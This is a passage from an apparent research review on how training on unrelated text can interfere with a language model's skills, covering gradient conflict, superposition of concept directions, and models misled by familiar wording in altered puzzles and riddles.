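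The weight changes from a whole stage of training can be nearly perpendicular to those from other stages. *ACLArena* (2026) reports on a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, in four domains one after another, including mathematics, search and e-commerce. The cosines between the domains' weight changes were within 0.004 of zero. Because of the curvature term, this alone doesn't guarantee that the later stages left the earlier skills intact.

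A reader also cannot judge from the texts which gradients will agree. *GradientSpace* (2025) used Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to compare 500 pairs of sentences and found that similarity in meaning poorly predicted similarity between gradients.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues made the observation closest to the hypothesis. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and added up each source's estimated effect on the loss for a mathematical text. General web pages lowered that loss during the first few steps, but their effect quickly turned harmful, then faded to zero within the first 10,000 steps. They suggest that general text helps at first because it teaches grammar and common knowledge, and loses its relevance later. This explains the fading but not the harmful phase. General text can therefore interfere with a model's skill in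 mathematical text, at least for a while in a small model.

They also estimated how training texts affected the model's performance on a broad sample of the Pile, and about 16% of the texts had a harmful effect. When they removed these texts and trained again, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same loss. But many of the removed texts were of low quality, and the steps that would have been spent on them went to better texts, so the result doesn't measure the harm from good but unrelated text.

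Updates from different texts seem to conflict more late in training. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) examined whether each piece of text moved a model towards the weights it had at the end of its training. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, 0–1% of the pieces moved the model away from its final weights during the first half of training, and 8–10% did so near the end. The least helpful pieces by this measure came disproportionately from science and computing in the first half, and more often from books and literature later. Nishida and colleagues saw broadly the same shift across 18 training runs, with models of 70 million to 12 billion weights. The finding suggests that updates from different kinds of text conflict more once a model has learned what those texts have in common, although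 a piece of literature that moves a nearly finished model away from its final weights doesn't necessarily make it worse at science.

Gradients that seldom conflict can still interfere with each other. Li and colleagues trained the same 750-million-weight model in three ways. It averaged 46.4% on four general tests when every batch contained all six sources, 44.3% when the sources took turns in a fixed order, and 42.7% when each batch came from one source picked at random. According to the dot-product formula, the order should hardly matter, because separate small steps add up to the same total as a joint one. The difference must come from something the formula leaves out, such as curvature, the greater noise of single-source steps, or the effect of constantly changing gradients on Adam. This result fits Huang and colleagues' finding that wider gaps between examples hurt.

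Li and colleagues also trained models on single sources, and these did worse on the general tests than the model trained on the mixture. As one would expect, varied text helps with general tests, but the comparison doesn't settle what happens to a narrow skill.

### Cancellation between tokens

The strongest evidence of conflict in language model training concerns single tokens. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) investigated why a model's loss falls quickly at first and then much more slowly. They trained six models with 14 million to 472 million weights on web text and other general data. In each model, the slowdown came after about 5,000 to 6,000 steps.

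Progress can slow down for two reasons. The loss on individual tokens may change less, or it may change as much as before, with gains on some tokens and losses on others that cancel out. Write Δℓ for the change in one token's loss between two points in training. The average size of these changes, ignoring their signs, is

*M* = average of |Δℓ|

and the degree of cancellation is

*D* = 1 − |sum of Δℓ| / (sum of |Δℓ|)

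*D* is 0 if all tokens improve together and 1 if gains and losses cancel completely. From these definitions it follows that the change in the overall loss, Δ*L*, obeys

|Δ*L*| = *M* · (1 − *D*)

Suppose the loss changes by −0.4, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.1 on four tokens. The sizes of these changes add up to 1, so *M* is 0.25. The changes add up to −0.2, so *D* is 0.8. The overall loss falls by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is one fifth of the average size of the change on each token.

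During the slowdown, *M* fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower. *D* rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which cut 1 − *D* from 0.5 to 0.05 and made progress ten times slower. Cancellation was therefore by far the main cause. Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning, because the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

The researchers traced the cancellation to the gradients. The gradients of different tokens opposed each other most strongly at the time of the slowdown, and from then on the dot-product approximation predicted the changes in the tokens' losses almost perfectly. The researchers also considered whether the training steps were so long that they overshot the best weights for some tokens. In that case the loss should have curved more sharply along the direction of the steps, but it became flatter.

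Larger models suffer less from the slowdown. It starts at a lower loss, and progress afterwards is faster. The last column is calculated from the slopes that Mircea and colleagues fitted:

| Model size (weights) | Loss at the slowdown | Further fall in loss per doubling of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 4.05 | 0.9 |
| 144 million | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| 472 million | 3.16 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion (OLMo) | 2.86 | 2.3 |
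| 7 billion (OLMo) | 2.64 | 3.6 |

After the slowdown, cancellation was weaker in the larger of the six models. Larger models' gradients were more opposed when averaged over all weights, but these models also had more weights on which many tokens' gradients agreed, which left them directions in which to improve. Mircea and colleagues had only the loss curves for the two OLMo models, which another group had trained, because too few early copies of the weights were available to measure *D*.

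They measured this opposition between tokens, so it doesn't show that unrelated domains conflict. Even sentences in the same cookbook can oppose each other. If one continues "salt and" with "pepper" and another with "vinegar", a step that makes one continuation more likely tends to make the other less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. To test whether domains conflict, one would have to add up the changes within each domain first and then measure how far the totals cancel. *D* would remain high after this grouping if chess as a whole got worse whenever recipes as a whole got better, but it would drop if most of the conflict lay within the domains.

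Training on other text can also make updates within a domain conflict less. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained two kinds of models to forecast time series: models that had already learned language and models that started from random weights. In the models with random weights, the gradients of different series had almost nothing in common until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, and the loss began to fall only after that. In the models that had learned language, the gradients agreed from the first step and the loss fell immediately. The language text contained no forecasting lessons but had prepared the weights for forecasting, which is positive transfer through the same mechanism that could cause harm.

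### Removing the conflict from the gradients

If conflict between domains does much of the damage, a method that removes it should improve the results. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced such a method, PCGrad. When two gradients have a negative dot product, it removes from each the part that points against the other. The new gradient for A is

*g*_A − (*g*_A · *g*_B / |*g*_B|²) · *g*_B

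and the formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. PCGrad then adds the two. For the gradients from the earlier example, (3, 1) and (−2, 1), this gives (1, 2) + (−0.5, 1.5) = (0.5, 3.5). With a step size of 0.1, the losses change as follows:

| Step | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| On A only | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| On B only | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain sum of both gradients | −0.5 | 0 |
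| PCGrad | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The plain sum makes no progress on B, while PCGrad improves both. PCGrad's inventors reported gains of more than 30 percentage points when a system learned several tasks by reinforcement learning.

But a simple weighted sum of the task gradients can produce the same step. The PCGrad gradient in the example equals 1.5 times *g*_A plus 2 times *g*_B, so giving the two tasks weights of 1.5 and 2 would have the same effect. With two tasks, such weights always exist, although PCGrad recalculates their proportions at every step. A fair test therefore compares PCGrad with a well-chosen weighted sum. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) made this comparison across many language and vision tasks in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They found that special methods of this kind achieved nothing that ordinary training couldn't match.

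Later results mostly agree. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums did at least as well as the special methods, and describes finding good weights as the main remaining difficulty. An exhaustive search takes too much compute when there are many tasks, so *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) took its fixed weights from runs of the special methods. In language model pretraining, Li and colleagues found that PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing for a small model trained on several languages. PCGrad acts only when gradients conflict, which they seldom did, so it made few corrections.

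Differences in gradient size can also cause interference. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studied models that both interpret and produce images. The two tasks' gradients were nearly perpendicular but differed in size, so PCGrad's projection left them almost unchanged and the larger one continued to dominate. Similarly, a language model learns a small domain slowly when that domain contributes little to each training step, even if no other domain opposes it. The remedy is to give the domain a larger share of the training. Projection has a clearer purpose when two aims conflict. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) uses it to make a model forget certain material while protecting the rest of its knowledge.

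Studies disagree on whether gradient conflict predicts the final result. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, trained networks on combinations of tasks, mostly with images. More conflict was associated with poorer progress on the training examples, but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new ones. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that gradient conflict was consistent with later performance on two tasks, in language models first trained to represent different languages in similar ways. Gradients for classifying sentences tended to agree with that earlier training, while those for labelling parts of speech were often perpendicular or opposed to it.

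Mueller and colleagues' result may apply less to pretraining. Their networks trained on the same examples many times, so how well they fit those examples could differ from how well they did on new ones. That difference can't grow as large in a language model that sees most of its text only once, and slower progress in training means a worse model.

### Giving each domain its own weights

A more drastic remedy is to keep chess and recipes from changing the same weights, so that their updates can't conflict. One way is to train a separate copy of the model, called an expert, for each domain and then combine the copies' weights into one model.

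*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging experts trained on separate domains often produces a model that improves in one domain but gets much worse in another. According to the paper, experts trained in isolation drift so far apart that no combination of their weights works well for all domains. It proposes training each expert on a mixture that favours one domain but includes the others. In tests with Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, including the other domains made the experts merge much better, and the merged model came close to the single-domain experts on all of their tasks. Sharing one set of weights thus seems to have reduced performance in each domain only slightly, although the tests covered fine-tuning and not pretraining.

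Another way is to build the separation into the model. *TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) describes a network component that keeps updates from different kinds of text apart. After training on prose, Python code and mathematics in turn, a model with this component and about 9 billion weights lost roughly a quarter as much of its earlier ability as an ordinary model did. Ganguli doesn't disclose how the method works, so others can't check what produced the gain. He points to gradients that are at least 99.59% perpendicular, but that figure corresponds to an average cosine of 0.09, and Kim and colleagues found values closer to zero in ordinary models for texts that shared neither subject nor format. Perpendicular gradients alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

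A model with separate experts can do better for reasons other than reduced conflict, since extra weights also add capacity. The common mixture-of-experts design also separates domains only partly. GPT-OSS-120B uses this design, yet training it on Arabic questions changed its French score by 33 points. In most such models, the router chooses among experts in only some layers. Every token still passes through the same attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and all the experts read from and write to the same internal signal.

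## Concepts that share the same internal dimensions

A language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer for each token. The length of the list is the model's width. Many models with 7 or 8 billion weights have a width of 4,096 but can distinguish far more than 4,096 concepts. Concepts from chess and cooking therefore have to share the same numbers, and one concept may interfere with how the model reads another.

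### A concept as a direction

A list of *d* numbers is an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions, and the usual assumption is that each concept has its own direction in this space. Early evidence came from lists of numbers that stand for single words. Taking the arrow for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the arrow for "queen". If concepts with directions *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, all of length 1, are present with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the activations are

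*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + …

A later layer can read the strength of concept 1 from the dot product of *h* with *w*₁, which comes to

*f*₁ + (*w*₁ · *w*₂) *f*₂ + (*w*₁ · *w*₃) *f*₃ + …

Everything after *f*₁ is a spurious signal from other concepts that are present. This signal is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but a space with *d* dimensions can have at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions.

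*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In one experiment, a network had to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

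*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates why rarity matters with a single number that has to represent two concepts, each present with probability *p*. If a network stores only one concept, it makes an error whenever the other is present, which averages *p* errors. If it instead uses +1 for the first concept and −1 for the second, it makes errors only when both are present, because they cancel to 0 and it misses both. That averages 2*p*² errors. When *p* is 0.1, sharing the number reduces the average from 0.1 errors to 0.02.

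Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results applied to real networks. The evidence for superposition in language models is still mostly indirect, and models seem to represent some quantities along curves instead of single directions.

### How large the spurious signal is

Random directions give a useful estimate. As with random gradients, their overlap is typically about 1/√*d*, which is 0.016 for a width of 4,096. If *k* other concepts are present at full strength, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel. Their squares add up to about *k*/*d*, so the total is typically about

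√(*k*/*d*)

With 50 concepts present and a width of 4,096, this is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11, compared with a signal of 1 from a concept that is present. With 1,000 concepts present, it would be about 0.49.

The number of concepts the model has stored doesn't appear in this formula. A cooking concept interferes with the reading of a chess concept only while it is active, and most cooking concepts are inactive during a chess game. Learning about recipes therefore doesn't by itself add this kind of noise.

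However, storing more concepts creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign that a concept is present. If the noise follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.11, the reading for an absent concept exceeds 0.5 about three times in a million. A model with 10,000 stored concepts would have one false alarm every 30 tokens or so, and a model with a million would have about three per token. These figures are only an illustration, since real directions aren't random and a network can learn a stricter cut-off.

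A trained network can also arrange its directions better than chance, but only up to a point. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, the average squared overlap between *n* directions can't be lower than

(*n* − *d*) / (*d* · (*n* − 1))

The unavoidable overlap is zero when there are as many concepts as dimensions. It is about half of 1/*d* with twice as many concepts and 90% of 1/*d* with ten times as many, and it never exceeds 1/*d*. Extra concepts therefore raise it most when a model is just running out of perpendicular directions, and hardly change it when the model already stores ten concepts per dimension.

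### Why recovery can be exact in theory and fragile in practice

Overlap need not cause errors. Suppose 50 out of a million concepts are present. If those 50 are identified, the 4,096 activations give 4,096 equations, enough to solve for the 50 unknown strengths. A different set of 50 could produce the same activations only if some combination of at most 100 directions cancelled out exactly. For example, three directions at 120° to each other in a plane add up to zero, so three equally strong concepts with those directions would produce the same activations as none. But among directions in general position in 4,096 dimensions, no combination of 100 or fewer cancels out, even if some of the directions are close together. Because few concepts are present at once, the activations can determine all of their strengths exactly.

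Noise makes concepts harder to separate when their directions are close. Suppose two concepts in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ). Only the second concept affects the second coordinate, so a decoder finds its strength by dividing that coordinate by sin θ, which also divides any noise in the coordinate by sin θ. If the noise is 0.05, the error is 0.05 when the directions are perpendicular. When they are 6° apart, sin θ is about 0.1 and the error is about 0.5, which is enough to mistake an absent concept for a present one.

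A network may also fail to use the best decoder. Known methods for exact recovery need a width roughly proportional to the number of concepts present, but they search for the combination of concepts that fits the activations, whereas a layer mostly applies one fixed linear step and a simple filter. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear step that works for every combination needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of concepts present.

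Using concepts is also harder than storing them. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, the number of new concepts a layer can compute from others grows at most about with the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially. Chess requires a lot of such computation. Superposition therefore doesn't remove the limit on the total information the weights can hold.

### Predicting errors from overlap

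If overlap causes errors, a model should fail most often when it has to combine concepts whose directions are close. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this prediction with a measure they call compositional interference. For a set *S* of relevant directions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, it is

CI = max over *i* of (1/|*S*|) · Σ_{*j*≠*i*} |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|

For each direction, the formula adds up its overlaps with the others and divides by the number of directions in the set. The score is the highest result. With only two directions, it is half their cosine, so it runs from 0 for perpendicular directions to 0.5 for parallel ones. Lu and colleagues estimated the directions from examples of each concept on its own, so they could compute the score for a combination without showing it to the model.

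The first experiments used small transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on SCAN, an artificial language in which commands such as "jump twice" translate into sequences of actions. The models had widths of 8 to 64, and each trained on 100,000 examples that covered between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. Every model that got between 20% and 99% of new commands right was more likely to fail on high-scoring commands. The relationship was weak for individual commands, where correlations between score and correctness ranged from −0.04 to −0.28.

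Lu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The pattern generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so length alone doesn't explain it. In 11 of 13 settings, the score also correlated more strongly with correctness than did either the concepts' frequency or how often they occurred together in training.

They then tested existing language models. One test used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born, and included only questions whose two steps the model could answer separately. The other used factual questions in ten languages. Its score measured how much the direction of a fact, taken from the English question, overlapped with a set of directions typical of the other language.

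To measure how well the score predicted errors, they ranked the questions from the highest score to the lowest and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking, with all the errors first, gets 1. A random ranking gets the model's error rate, which serves as the baseline. Some of the results:

| Test | Model | Baseline | Ranking by CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands in training | Width 12 | 0.297 | 0.459 |
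| SCAN, 8% of commands in training | Width 64 | 0.043 | 0.146 |
| SCAN, 16% of commands in training | Width 32 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Spanish | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.326 | 0.509 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
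| Facts in Chinese | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The score beat the baseline in all ten languages with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 7B, and in every language except Chinese with Qwen 2.5 14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese, so that the overlap with the English fact doesn't matter.

The score therefore helps predict where a model will fail, but only weakly. For two-step questions in Llama 3.2 3B, its correlation with correctness was −0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation between questions. The result also depends on how researchers process the activations. Activations form clusters by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the ranking of two-step questions did slightly worse than the baseline (0.778), and higher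 scores were associated with more correct answers. They found that the expected pattern still held within clusters, but that differences between clusters had hidden it.

The evidence is less consistent for whole categories of questions, which are closer to a target domain than single questions are. Llama 3.2 3B did clearly worse on categories of two-step questions when the categories had more overlap (a correlation of −0.61), but the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in the other two models. For categories of facts, the relationship was significant in five of ten languages.

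### Signs that models correct such errors

A network could suppress small spurious signals before they affect its output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested for this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. They pushed the activations in an early layer in a chosen direction and measured the resulting change near the end of the network. Small pushes had almost no effect, and the response rose sharply only when the push exceeded a certain size.

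They then compared pushes along a single concept with pushes along a mixture of two. To find a concept's direction, they averaged the differences between matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Let *x* and *y* be the parts of a push along the two concepts, each measured against the push that is large enough on its own. The threshold for a mixture fitted the curve

*x*^*p* + *y*^*p* = 1

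If *p* is 2, only the total size of the push matters. If *p* is higher, a mixture needs a larger push than a pure concept does. A network that corrects errors should have a *p* above 2, because it has to let real concepts through while suppressing small amounts of many others. In Gemma 2 9B, the median *p* was 2.30 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions and other controls. For concept directions, *p* was also above 2 in the other five models.

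With *p* at 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure push to have the same effect. The true value of *p* may be higher, because the researchers could only approximate the concepts' directions. In a small network with known concepts, *p* was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that the lack of response to small pushes might come from the network pulling unusual activations back towards familiar ones, rather than from correcting errors. In either case, a weak spurious signal from another subject would often do no harm.

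### Overlap that helps

The estimate of √(*k*/*d*) treats all spurious signals as noise with random signs. But when two concepts often occur together, a signal from one is evidence for the other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with a network that compressed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and then reconstructed them. The network had far fewer dimensions than the 10,000 possible words. It gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" strengthened the signal for "Christmas". If all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

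The network's reconstruction of some words depended almost entirely on related words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the list, but did much better when related words were present. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". When related words appeared without it, a filter usually suppressed the false signal.

Helpful overlap was most common when the network had very few dimensions or trained with weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clear clusters. With 800, the clusters were weaker unless the network trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues studied only this simple network and don't fully explain when overlap helps or hurts, but their result may explain a small irregularity in Lu and colleagues' data. In OLMo and Qwen, the two-step questions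 with the highest scores were not consistently the hardest.

Because chess and cookery seldom occur together, a network can represent their concepts in the same dimensions and they will seldom interfere, though the overlap also has little benefit. Interference is more likely when a prompt activates both subjects, for instance through a word such as "fork" that has a meaning in each.

### Making concepts nearly perpendicular

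If overlap holds a model back, reducing it should improve performance. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, came close to testing this with Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a sparse autoencoder halfway through the model. This network rewrites the activations as a combination of 20 directions from a list of 65,536. They trained it with a penalty on overlap between the directions, then fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. Without the penalty, the directions did not become nearly perpendicular.

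The penalty removed much of the overlap between concepts, which made it easier to change one without disturbing others. In 3,960 tests, the researchers replaced the direction for one first name with the direction for another while the model solved a word problem. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. However, the penalty did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

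This is evidence against overlap doing much harm in ordinary use, but only for one layer of a small model after brief fine-tuning. With only 20 directions active at a time, there may also have been little interference to remove. And because all the fine-tuning was on maths, the experiment can't show whether overlap with other subjects had lowered the model's accuracy.

### The missing link to unrelated text

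Lu and colleagues showed that overlap predicts mistakes, but nobody in these studies added unrelated text and measured how the overlap changed. In the SCAN models, the directions changed with the width and with the variety of commands in training, neither of which is the same as adding another subject. Overlap and mistakes could also have a common cause. A model trained too little on a concept may fail to give it a distinct direction and also make errors with it, whatever else it has learned.

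Theory makes it plausible that training on other text could increase overlap. In the small networks of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), directions must overlap once a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, though it may leave some concepts out altogether. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trend, with little overlap when a network compresses its concepts slightly and a lot when it compresses them strongly. But these networks store lists of artificial concepts. A language model that learns about recipes might place the new concepts where they don't affect chess, or it might already have so much overlap that more concepts make no difference.

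An experiment could test whether shared dimensions cause the interference by training several models on the same SCAN examples, with different amounts of unrelated text mixed in throughout training. Researchers would train models of several widths, with several runs of each, and measure the directions of the same SCAN concepts in every model. If shared dimensions are the cause, these concepts should overlap more as the amount of other text grows, and errors should increase mainly on commands whose concepts overlap more. Another group of models could train on equally long text with very few distinct concepts, such as a handful of recipes repeated many times. The SCAN concepts should overlap much less in that group, while other effects of extra training would remain.

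Even this would not show whether the overlap caused the errors. To test that, the researchers could retrain the models on the same mixture with a penalty like Miller and colleagues', applied only to the SCAN concepts, and compare the results with those from an equally strong penalty on unrelated directions. If only the penalty on SCAN concepts reduced errors to the level of the models trained without other text, overlap would be the cause. If that penalty separated the directions but the errors remained, something else would have to be causing them, such as limited capacity or conflicting updates.

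## Familiar wording that calls up the wrong association

A model can have a skill and still get a question wrong because the question resembles training text in which a different answer was usual, and the model continues it as that kind of text. Unlike overlap between directions, this error doesn't depend on how many features share the model's internal dimensions.

### How the commoner reading wins

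The same words turn up in several kinds of text, so a language model has to infer from the prompt which kind it is dealing with. Write *k* for a kind of text. The best possible prediction for the next token is then an average over the kinds:

P(next | prompt) = Σₖ P(*k* | prompt) · P(next | prompt, *k*)

The weight P(*k* | prompt) is proportional to how common text of kind *k* is, multiplied by how likely the prompt is in such text.

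Suppose a certain wording appears 1,000 times as often in a famous riddle as in an ordinary question. Someone changes one word to turn the riddle into an ordinary question, and the new word is 100 times as likely in an ordinary question as in a copy of the riddle. The odds still favour the riddle by 10 to 1, so a model that follows these odds gives the riddle's answer about 91% of the time. Real models don't follow them exactly, but training to predict the next token pushes them towards doing so.

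If this explanation is right, other text does harm only when it shares wording with the target domain. Training on another thousand copies of the riddle would make the error more likely, but adding a thousand recipes would have no effect on it. Rewording the question or giving a clearer cue can help distinguish a wrong association from ignorance, because either change should restore a skill the model already has, without further training, but can't teach it a new one.

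Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that a two-token cue can greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics test. Olmo 3 7B, before any training to follow instructions, solved 42% of the problems. When the researchers made every response begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 78% with the same weights. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in the later part of the model's training data, which suggests that the cue got its effect from those examples.

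To test this, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of that data and repeated this part of the training. When responses had to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data was right 2.4% of the time, and in one response it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data was right 37.2% of the time, and it still used "chicken" for the bird or the food elsewhere. The released model's accuracy was 38% without "Okay". Adding the word at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy to about 70%, but adding it at the start of later paragraphs lowered accuracy to below 31%. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, and they note that the effect may be unusually strong in models whose training data so often pair one opening with reasoning.

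### Altered versions of famous puzzles

A model has seen the answers to well-known puzzles many times, but a small change to the question can make the familiar answer wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 such puzzles to make them trivial. In the original version of one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but showing this takes a proof. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a different yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

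For 64 of the altered puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a different setting, such as football fans who change teams. These are some of the scores, in per cent correct:

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
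| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models tested on this set improved after the rewording, by 5 to 19 points. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording must have caused at least part of the failure. It probably wasn't the only cause, because GPT-4o still missed almost half of the reworded puzzles, which were meant to be obvious. Checking only final answers can also hide the problem. The o1 model answered the altered chameleon puzzle correctly, but it did so by adapting the proof from the original, and its solution missed the simpler point that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

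In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern when they tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the solution to the original puzzle.

Models from 2026 still make this error. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 30 riddles and an altered version of each, asking every question ten times. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. The models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the riddles. In nine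 out of ten of the models' errors on the altered versions, they had treated the question as a trick question.

The models differed a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across riddles and twins and had the smallest drop, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. None used an extended reasoning mode, so the results may overstate the problem for models that do. In Malek and colleagues' tests, reasoning models generally did better than the others on the altered puzzles.

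To test whether memory of the riddles was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest. The better a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds multiplied by 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the twin (odds multiplied by 0.76). This is good evidence that learning one text can hurt performance on another, but it is a correlation, since nobody trained the same model with and without the riddles. Each riddle is also closely related to its twin, so the result may not extend to unrelated text.

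Rewording a problem can also lower a model's score. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models were almost perfect on most classic probability paradoxes, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the problems without changing their structure. The familiar wording had been calling up the right answers, which the models were worse at working out for themselves. A fall in scores after rewording therefore points to a missing skill, whereas a rise points to a wrong association.

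A familiar source doesn't always draw a model towards the original answer either. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from 48 public logic puzzles so that several solutions, including the original, became valid. It then compared how often three open models gave the original solution with the rate forecast from a mixture of solving procedures. The differences were +0.51, −0.05 and +0.60 percentage points, each with an uncertainty of about 5 points or more. The models may never have seen these puzzles in training, so the most likely explanation is that the effect depends on the model having thoroughly memorised the answer.

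### When belief or style overrides the question

Whether a conclusion is believable can also mislead a model in logic puzzles. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. A model that has seen many statements that penguins can't fly may call the argument invalid, even if it correctly judges the same form when the words are meaningless.

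*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies up to 2024 that found that models tend to accept plausible conclusions whether or not the conclusions follow from the premises. The effect has become small in the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on arguments in which logic and belief agreed and on arguments in which they conflicted. Twelve did better when the two agreed. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points, but it was below 2 points in the top models and as high as 46.9 in weaker ones.

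Researchers still considered the problem worth a competition in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes its 960 arguments, balanced between valid and invalid, believable and unbelievable. The score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE, the content effect, measures how far believability sways the answers. A system with an accuracy of 95 keeps all 95 points if CE is 0, but only 34 if CE is 5.

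Sentence patterns can also act as cues. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), researchers trained OLMo 2 models on artificial data in which each subject area had its own sentence patterns. The models answered well when a question used its subject's usual pattern, but accuracy fell by 40 to 60 percentage points in almost every setting when the question used a pattern from another subject. This result is close to the hypothesis because the misleading pattern came from a different subject. However, the link between pattern and subject was much stronger than in natural text, where people use similar sentence patterns to ask about chess and cookery.

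### Common facts that overshadow rare ones

A wrong association can also lead a model to combine parts of true statements into a false one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this overshadowing and reports that it happens even when all of the training text is true. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". "North Korea" is so strongly linked to that name that the word "singer" had little effect on the answer.

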